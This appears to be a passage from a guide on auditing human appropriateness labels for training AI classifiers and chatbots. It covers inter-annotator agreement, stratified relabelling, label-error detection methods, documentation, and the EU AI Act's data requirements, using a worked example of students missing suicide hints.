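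Much of the disagreement that an entropy filter would delete therefore comes from consistent differences between annotators. They may differ in moral outlook, or some may consistently misread the same part of the guide. Ren and colleagues could not investigate this because they had no access to the data collected on the annotators' politics and values. Their most detailed model was worse than the standard one at predicting merged labels, so a developer who tested only on merged labels would have rejected it.

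Basic demographic data may not be enough to explain such differences. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) studied attempts to "cancel" people and had annotators fill in a questionnaire about moral foundations. The annotators agreed only weakly about what was acceptable (0.22 on a scale similar to kappa). Gender and age had no statistically significant relationship with their moral foundations, so the researchers grouped the annotators by their questionnaire answers instead.

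*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) collected much more information about the annotators and their reasons. Five graduate students labelled 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese for hate speech and moral content. Like the Reddit annotators, they had lectures, reading, discussions and practice, but also stayed in regular contact with the researchers to discuss unclear cases. Before starting, they answered questions about their politics, religion, income, personality and moral values. For each moral label, they highlighted the words that justified it, which can help a reviewer tell a misreading from a different moral view.

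The two Portuguese annotators reached a kappa above 0.6 in every category after a discussion that cleared up some misunderstandings and raised their agreement. Talking can correct mistakes, but it can also lead one person to give up a reasonable view, the risk the Reddit researchers had warned about. English, Italian and Persian had only one annotator each. Even a detailed survey of the Persian annotator can't show whether another Persian speaker would have labelled the tweets differently.

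## How to audit a set of appropriateness labels

An audit checks how people made a set of labels, how often the labels are wrong, and for which kinds of item. A developer rarely needs to relabel everything, because a few hundred well-chosen items can reveal the worst problems. Suppose the panel of three students labels 20,000 replies to bereaved users, with the same error rates as before. In 2,000 of these replies, the chatbot ignores a hint of suicidal thinking. The students' majority vote wrongly approves about 90% of those, and it is wrong on about 10% of the other 18,000. The developer knows none of this when the audit begins.

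### Who labelled the items, and how

The developer should start with the records of the labelling project.

| Question | What the records show | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who labelled? | Three students from one course, without clinical training | They may all miss the same things |
| What did they see? | The user's last message and the chatbot's reply | Earlier messages may contain warning signs |
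| What was the question? | "Is this reply appropriate?", with a two-rule guide and no "unsure" button | A student in doubt had to guess |
| What was the pay? | A fixed sum per reply | Students earned more per hour by hurrying |
| How did the developer merge the labels? | By majority vote, with the individual votes still in a log | The developer can still find the split votes |

*Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compares labelling with content analysis, a method social scientists have used for generations. The standard steps of content analysis make a good checklist: writing definitions with examples, training several people to apply them, having those people label some of the same items independently, measuring how often they agree, settling disagreements by a stated method, and revising the definitions where necessary. The student panel had a guide and a rule for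 merging votes, but no training, and nobody revised the guide after seeing where the students disagreed.

The records don't prove that any particular label is wrong, but they can help the developer decide which labels to check. Three people with the same background could easily all miss the same sign of danger, so the developer should include many messages from users who may be at risk in the audit.

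### Drawing a sample and relabelling it

Next, qualified people relabel a random sample. They should not see the old labels, because people tend to confirm a label that is already in front of them. If a share *p* of the *n* labels in the sample turns out to be wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For example, 40 errors in 400 items give an error rate of 10% with a margin of about 3 points, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. The margin is much wider for a small subgroup. If 4 of 40 items are wrong, the rate is again 10%, but the margin is about 9 points. The formula for this margin is also unreliable for such small numbers. Wilson's formula is better and gives a range of 4% to 23%.

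A random sample of 400 from the students' dataset would contain only about 40 missed hints. The developer can learn more by *stratifying* the sample, which means dividing the dataset into kinds of item and drawing a set number from each. The table shows a typical result if clinicians relabel 200 of each kind.

| Kind of reply | In the dataset | Relabelled | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
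| Ignores a hint of suicidal thinking | 2,000 | 200 | 179 | 89.5% ± 4 points |
| All others | 18,000 | 200 | 21 | 10.5% ± 4 points |

Half of the relabelled items are wrong, but this overstates the dataset's error rate because the sample contains far too many missed hints. The developer corrects for this by weighting the error rate for each kind of item by that kind's share of the dataset, which gives 0.1 × 89.5% + 0.9 × 10.5% = 18.4%.

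The developer can't know in advance which replies ignore a hint. A keyword search or a language model could flag messages that might contain one, and the sample could then draw equally from the flagged and unflagged messages. Weighting the results by the actual size of each group keeps the total a fair estimate even if the flag makes mistakes. However, the hints it misses will be scattered among thousands of unflagged messages, where the sample is thin. If a kind of reply makes up 1% of a group, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of missing it entirely.

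The audit sample has to include items on which annotators agreed unanimously. Relabelling only the items on which they disagreed would save money, but in the student panel it would miss many of the errors. It would cover 92% of the wrong labels on ordinary replies and only 43% of those on missed hints. The other 57% were on missed hints that the students had unanimously approved.

The clinicians also need clear instructions. If they judge replies by professional standards while the students followed the two-rule guide, a disagreement may reflect a gap in the guide rather than a labelling mistake. To tell which, the developer can ask the clinicians whether the reply satisfies the guide and whether they would let the chatbot send it. If it satisfies the guide but they would not let the chatbot send it, the guide needs changing.

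At least two clinicians should label each item, because reference labels can also be wrong. If 10% of the students' labels are wrong and the clinicians make independent mistakes on 5% of items, the two sets will differ on 14% of items, which exaggerates the students' error rate. When the clinicians still disagree after discussing an item, the developer should count it as contested instead of forcing a single label.

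### What agreement between annotators means

Two annotators who click yes most of the time will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this by comparing their actual rate of agreement, A, with the rate C that would result if each kept the same share of yeses but clicked independently of the other:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C).

Suppose two students each confirm 90% of replies and agree on 84%. By chance, they would both confirm 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of replies and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Out of 100 replies, the students both confirm 82 and both reject 2. Each student rejects 10, so when one rejects a reply, the other does too only one time in five.

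If each student had instead confirmed half of the replies and they still agreed on 84%, kappa would have been 0.68, so a developer should be careful when comparing kappas from datasets with different shares of yeses. It also helps to report the raw counts. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, while Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can be used for more than two.

High agreement can still come from a shared error, and kappa reveals the student panel's shared error no better than the plain agreement rate does. If half of the 20,000 replies are appropriate, kappa between any two students is 0.35. It would be 0.36 if the students recognised the hints as often as they recognise other faults.

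Low agreement can have many causes, including carelessness, a vague guide, missing context and different values. Comparing each annotator's labels with the majority label can help narrow them down. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) reports this comparison for eight labelling tasks. Kappa with the majority label was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators who judged whether a text expressed disgust, and for more than 450 of the 1,481 who judged whether texts were positive or negative.

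The researchers acknowledge that some of these annotators may have been careless or misunderstood the task. Disgust may also be rare in the texts, which would lower kappa. But in the positive-or-negative task, Black annotators agreed with the majority label less than white annotators did, with an average kappa of 0.37 compared with 0.42. The gap is much smaller than the variation within each group, but random carelessness probably would not produce it. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or politics. A developer who removed everyone with a low kappa could remove more members of one group than another, so it is better to read some of those annotators' labels first.

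### Repeated items and items with known answers

Developers can also build checks into the labelling itself, such as showing an annotator some items twice, several days apart and mixed in with new ones. As in the small retest of chatbot comparisons, a student who makes independent mistakes one time in five gives the same answer twice 68% of the time. A student who is wrong four times in five repeats her answers just as often. Both error rates occur in the student panel, the first on ordinary replies and the second on missed hints. Repeated items are therefore good for finding slips and answers from people with no real opinion, but they can't reveal a mistake an annotator makes every time.

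Another check is to mix in items with known answers. This catches people who click at random, use a program to do the work or haven't read the guide. Suppose the developer includes 20 such items and requires 14 correct answers. An annotator who is right 80% of the time has a 91% chance of passing, while someone who guesses has a 6% chance. Raising the pass mark to 16 would keep out nearly all guessers, but it would also fail 37% of annotators who are right 80% of the time. About half of the known answers should be "inappropriate", since otherwise a person who always clicks "appropriate" could pass.

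Known-answer items test only what the person who chose them thought of. Developers tend to choose clear cases, which are easy to defend if an annotator complains. The three students could pass a test made up of rude and polite replies and still miss every hint. Worse, if the person who wrote the answers had also missed the hints, a student who noticed them would be marked wrong for a correct answer. The clinicians' relabelled sample is a good source of harder test items, if both clinicians agreed on the answer.

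This kind of test is unsuitable when a developer wants annotators' own views. Munir and colleagues warn that data workers in insecure jobs may give the answers they think a client wants to avoid losing pay. If the test includes contested questions about tone or politics, annotators can learn to copy the developer's opinions. The developer would then see more agreement but learn less about what people think.

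### Estimating reliability from the votes alone

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each annotator is without any known answers. For a yes-or-no label, their model uses the two rates that Snow and colleagues estimated from expert labels: how often each annotator says yes when the right answer is yes, and how often when it is no. A program estimates these rates and the right answers together:

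1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Use the provisional answers to estimate each annotator's two rates.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to reliable annotators.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures settle.

Suppose the program finds that one student is right 95% of the time and the other two 60% of the time, and that half of all replies are appropriate. If the first student labels a reply appropriate and the other two label it inappropriate, the odds that it is appropriate are (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.4 / 0.6)², or about 8.4 to 1, so the first student's label outweighs the other two. The method is also good at finding people who always click yes or have confused the two buttons.

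However, like Snow and colleagues' weights, the model depends on annotators making independent mistakes. It also assumes that an annotator is equally likely to recognise every inappropriate reply. Both assumptions fail when annotators miss hints, and adding a better annotator may not help.

Suppose a clinician also labels all 20,000 replies without error. Of these, 10,000 are appropriate, 8,000 are plainly inappropriate and 2,000 ignore a hint. The students confirm each reply that ignores a hint with probability 0.8, the same as for appropriate replies. The model can therefore fit everybody's votes perfectly by counting 12,000 replies as appropriate and estimating that the clinician wrongly rejects one in six of them. When all three students confirm a reply that ignores a hint and the clinician rejects it, the model gives a 94% probability that the reply is appropriate. More replies of the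 same kinds would make the estimates more precise but would not correct them.

The developer can avoid this by treating the clinician's labels as known answers and estimating the students' rates separately for messages that may contain a hint. But the developer must already know that such messages are a problem, because fitting the model to the votes could not have shown it.

### Searching for errors with a trained model

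Other methods use the content of the items as well as the votes. *Confident learning*, which Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021, trains a classifier on most of the labelled items and uses it to predict labels for the rest, holding out a different part each time until every item has a prediction. Each category's threshold is the average probability that the classifier gives to that category on items that carry its label. If the classifier gives an item labelled "appropriate" a probability of being inappropriate that reaches the "inappropriate" threshold, the label is a suspected error.

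Confident learning works well when mistakes are scattered among items whose labels are mostly right. In the student dataset, a classifier that learned the majority labels perfectly would give ordinary appropriate replies a 90% probability of being appropriate and plainly inappropriate ones a 10% probability. Confident learning would then find all of the roughly 1,870 wrong labels on ordinary replies.

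But the classifier would also give the missed hints a 90% probability of being appropriate, because that is how often the majority approved them. The method would therefore flag the 210 correct labels on these replies, where at least two students had noticed the problem, and none of the 1,790 or so wrong ones. A developer who automatically changed every flagged label would erase the only correct labels on the replies that matter most.

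Chong and colleagues proposed a simpler method in 2022. They trained a language model on the labels, then scored other items from the same dataset by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded label. A person checks the items with the highest scores first. In the student example, a correctly rejected hint would score 2.26 and a wrongly approved one 0.11, so the person would again check the correct label before the wrong one.

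The researchers tested both methods on IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative. Confident learning had flagged 1,310 reviews, and five workers re-judged each one. A majority upheld the original label for 59% of the reviews and chose a different label for 14%, while the remaining 27% had no majority. The workers upheld only about 31% of the labels flagged by a group of three language models. Many of the reviews whose labels were not upheld may therefore be ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

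The workers who checked the labels also had to be checked, because under an earlier procedure some spent unreasonably little time on each review and often disagreed with both experts and other workers. After Chong and colleagues added further safeguards, the workers' kappa rose from 0.13 to 0.46 on the film reviews and from 0.01 to 0.56 on a set of Amazon reviews.

Their experiment on tweets is more useful for judging how well these methods find shared errors, because experts had labelled every word. The table shows the share of wrong labels a person would find by checking as many words as there were wrong labels.

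| How the person chooses words to check | Individual workers' errors (5% of words) | Errors in the majority vote (20% of words) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5% | 20% |
| Confident learning | 36% | 44% |
| Three language models | 66% | 48% |

The language models were much better than confident learning at finding individual workers' errors, but only slightly better at finding errors that most workers had made. Confident learning used an older, weaker classifier in this test. Combining confident learning with the language models barely changed the results, so the gain seems to come from the better models rather than the ranking formula.

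Correcting the top-ranked labels in the test data had similarly uneven effects. When the errors came from individual workers, the corrections raised the trained model's measured accuracy from 89.3% to 92.9%, almost exactly its true accuracy of 93.0%. When the errors were in the majority vote, measured accuracy was still 88.5% after the corrections, although the model was right on only 82.0% of words. Chong and colleagues also warn against using a model to clean test data that will be used to compare models, because the cleaning may favour the models most similar to the one used for it.

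A developer can also use a language model that has never seen the students' labels to judge the replies by the written guide. It might well recognise the hints, because it didn't learn from people who missed them. But it may have blind spots of its own, so the clinicians should check some of the labels that match its judgments as well as those that don't.

### Testing the trained model

Once the audit has found where the labels failed, the developer should test the model on those kinds of item, using the clinicians' labels as the standard. The developer should report accuracy separately for each kind, because a single figure for the whole dataset could hide poor accuracy on one of them.

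To test a classifier, the developer might keep 100 of the relabelled hint replies out of training. If the classifier approves about 90 of them, it has probably learned the students' error. For a more precise test, the developer could pair the reply "I'm sorry for your loss, and work may take your mind off things" with a message that contains a hint, then with the same message without it. If the two scores are nearly the same, the hint has little effect. When the hint is present, a reward model should score a reply that asks about the user's safety above one that only comforts her.

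If the developer trained a chatbot with these scores, clinicians should also write new messages to the chatbot and judge its answers. The rest of the training may have removed a flaw that came from the labels, or the chatbot may have learned the same flaw elsewhere. Some messages should resemble a hint at suicide without being one, for example "I'm flying home to be with my mother". If the chatbot responds by asking about suicide, it has learned to react to the phrase rather than to signs of danger.

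The same tests are useful after the developer corrects the labels and retrains the model. Even if the new classifier rejects all 100 hint replies, it could approve up to about 3% of such replies in general, because a sample of 100 is too small to rule out a rate that low.

### Repairing the labels

If the clinicians decided that many bad replies met the guide's criteria, the developer should rewrite the guide before paying for more labels. Clear rules raised accuracy in the experiment with photographs of building entrances. In this case, the developer could add a rule that annotators should treat a wish to be with a dead relative as a possible sign of danger. The developer should try the new guide on a small batch and check those labels too.

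Relabelling by experts can be good value when annotators share errors that depend on specialist knowledge. The majority vote of three students leaves about 3,700 of the 20,000 replies wrongly labelled. Adding two more students to every reply would take 40,000 further labels and leave about 2,900 errors, but errors on the missed hints would increase. If the developer could identify the 2,000 hint replies and a clinician labelled them correctly, about 1,900 errors would remain. In practice, the developer would miss some hints and the clinician would make some mistakes, but the clinician would cost no more than the extra students even at twenty times the price per label.

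Annotators can also discuss their disagreements. In *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief*, Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues (2025) had six people label sentences from Twitter and Reddit for prejudice against autistic people. One was an expert in detecting hate speech, the other five were graduate students, and all had received training on autism. After each round, the group discussed the sentences they disagreed about most, and the researchers revised the labels in response.

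In the first round, annotators had to separate explicit from implicit prejudice, and their agreement was about −0.3, worse than chance. It rose to about 0.2 in the second round, after the researchers added a category for unrelated sentences. Agreement was highest, at a moderate level, once the categories were much simpler. The researchers converted all the scores to a yes-or-no scale before comparing them, so having fewer categories doesn't fully explain the improvement. But each round used different sentences, and the annotators were gaining practice, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of discussion.

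The discussions did reveal problems that a kappa score could not. More than half of the difficult sentences needed more context. One referred to a state insurance bill by its number, which meant nothing to annotators who didn't know the bill. Such cases require showing annotators where the sentence came from, because extra votes don't supply the missing context.

Higher agreement doesn't mean that labels are more accurate. In one case, annotators discussed a sentence from a clinical description of young autistic children and changed its label from implicitly to explicitly prejudiced, partly because it used the word "atypical". They may have learned to recognise a harmful way of talking about autism, or they may have adopted an opinion that many autistic people and doctors don't share. Rizvi and colleagues had no outside reference labels to settle which. In the student panel, discussion could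 help if a clinician explained the hints, but without one, two students could talk the third out of a correct answer. Annotators should therefore record their own labels before any discussion, and the developer should keep the labels from before and after.

Keeping individual labels makes later audits possible. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of detail in published datasets: a single merged label, the share of annotators who chose each label, every annotator's label under an anonymous code, and these individual labels plus information about the annotators' backgrounds. With only the shares, a developer can find the split votes but can't tell whether the same person dissented each time. The researchers recommend publishing individual labels, preferably anonymously, and adding background information when this can be done responsibly. If the annotators were three students from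 one course, for example, a few background facts could easily identify them.

### Documentation

The records the developer needs at the start of the audit are often missing when someone else made the dataset. Geiger and colleagues examined 164 papers from 2010 to 2018 about classifiers trained on tweets, checking whether they reported details such as who labelled the data, what instructions they had, whether several people labelled the same items, and how much crowd workers earned. Reporting varied widely, and the papers seemed to fall into one group that reported much of this information and another that reported little. The sample is small and covers only one kind of research, but the more recent review found information about annotators' training for just 18.7% of tasks, which suggests that the problem has persisted.

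The project's own labellers were five undergraduates working for course credit, who each read every paper independently and answered 13 questions about it. They agreed too little in the first round, so the team revised the questions and instructions, which grew to about 1,300 words with definitions and examples. The students then did a second round. On average, all five gave the same answer 84.4% of the time. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion, with the team leader making the final decision.

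Geiger and colleagues propose judging documentation by whether a reader with enough resources could follow it and produce a substantially similar dataset. They add that this test works better for questions with a stable right answer than for those without one. To pass this test for the student panel, the developer would have to publish the guide, the exact question and buttons, what the students saw, how it recruited and paid them, and how it merged their votes. It should also publish the audit results for each kind of reply and state what the audit did not cover.

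### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this work a legal duty for developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain systems used for biometric identification or as safety components of products. The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires these developers to manage their training, validation and test data properly, including its annotation, labelling, cleaning and aggregation. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, check the data for certain harmful biases, and identify gaps.

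The data must also suit the system's purpose, represent the people concerned well enough and, "to the best extent possible", contain no errors or gaps. That qualifier matters because no large set of human labels is free of errors, but the Commission's short summary of the article omits it. The article sets no maximum error rate and no method for counting errors when people reasonably disagree. A developer could address the counting problem by stating whether its labels record compliance with a written policy or the views of a particular group, which fits the duty to set out what the data measure.

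The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to include, where relevant, the origin of the data, how the developer selected them, the labelling procedures and the cleaning methods. *TechOps* (2025) provides templates for this documentation. A developer who had audited the student panel as described above would already have most of the required information on labelling.

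Article 10 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing product-safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

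The delay was partly because the technical standards for meeting the requirements were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, a standard on quality management came out that month, but the others were still in preparation. Developers who follow these standards will be legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements.

Many chatbots and content filters will fall outside Article 10 because they are not high-risk systems. The chatbot for bereaved users would probably fall outside it too, unless its developer sold it for a regulated purpose such as medical treatment. If it did fall outside, the students' labels could be wrong about 90% of the missed hints without breaching the article.
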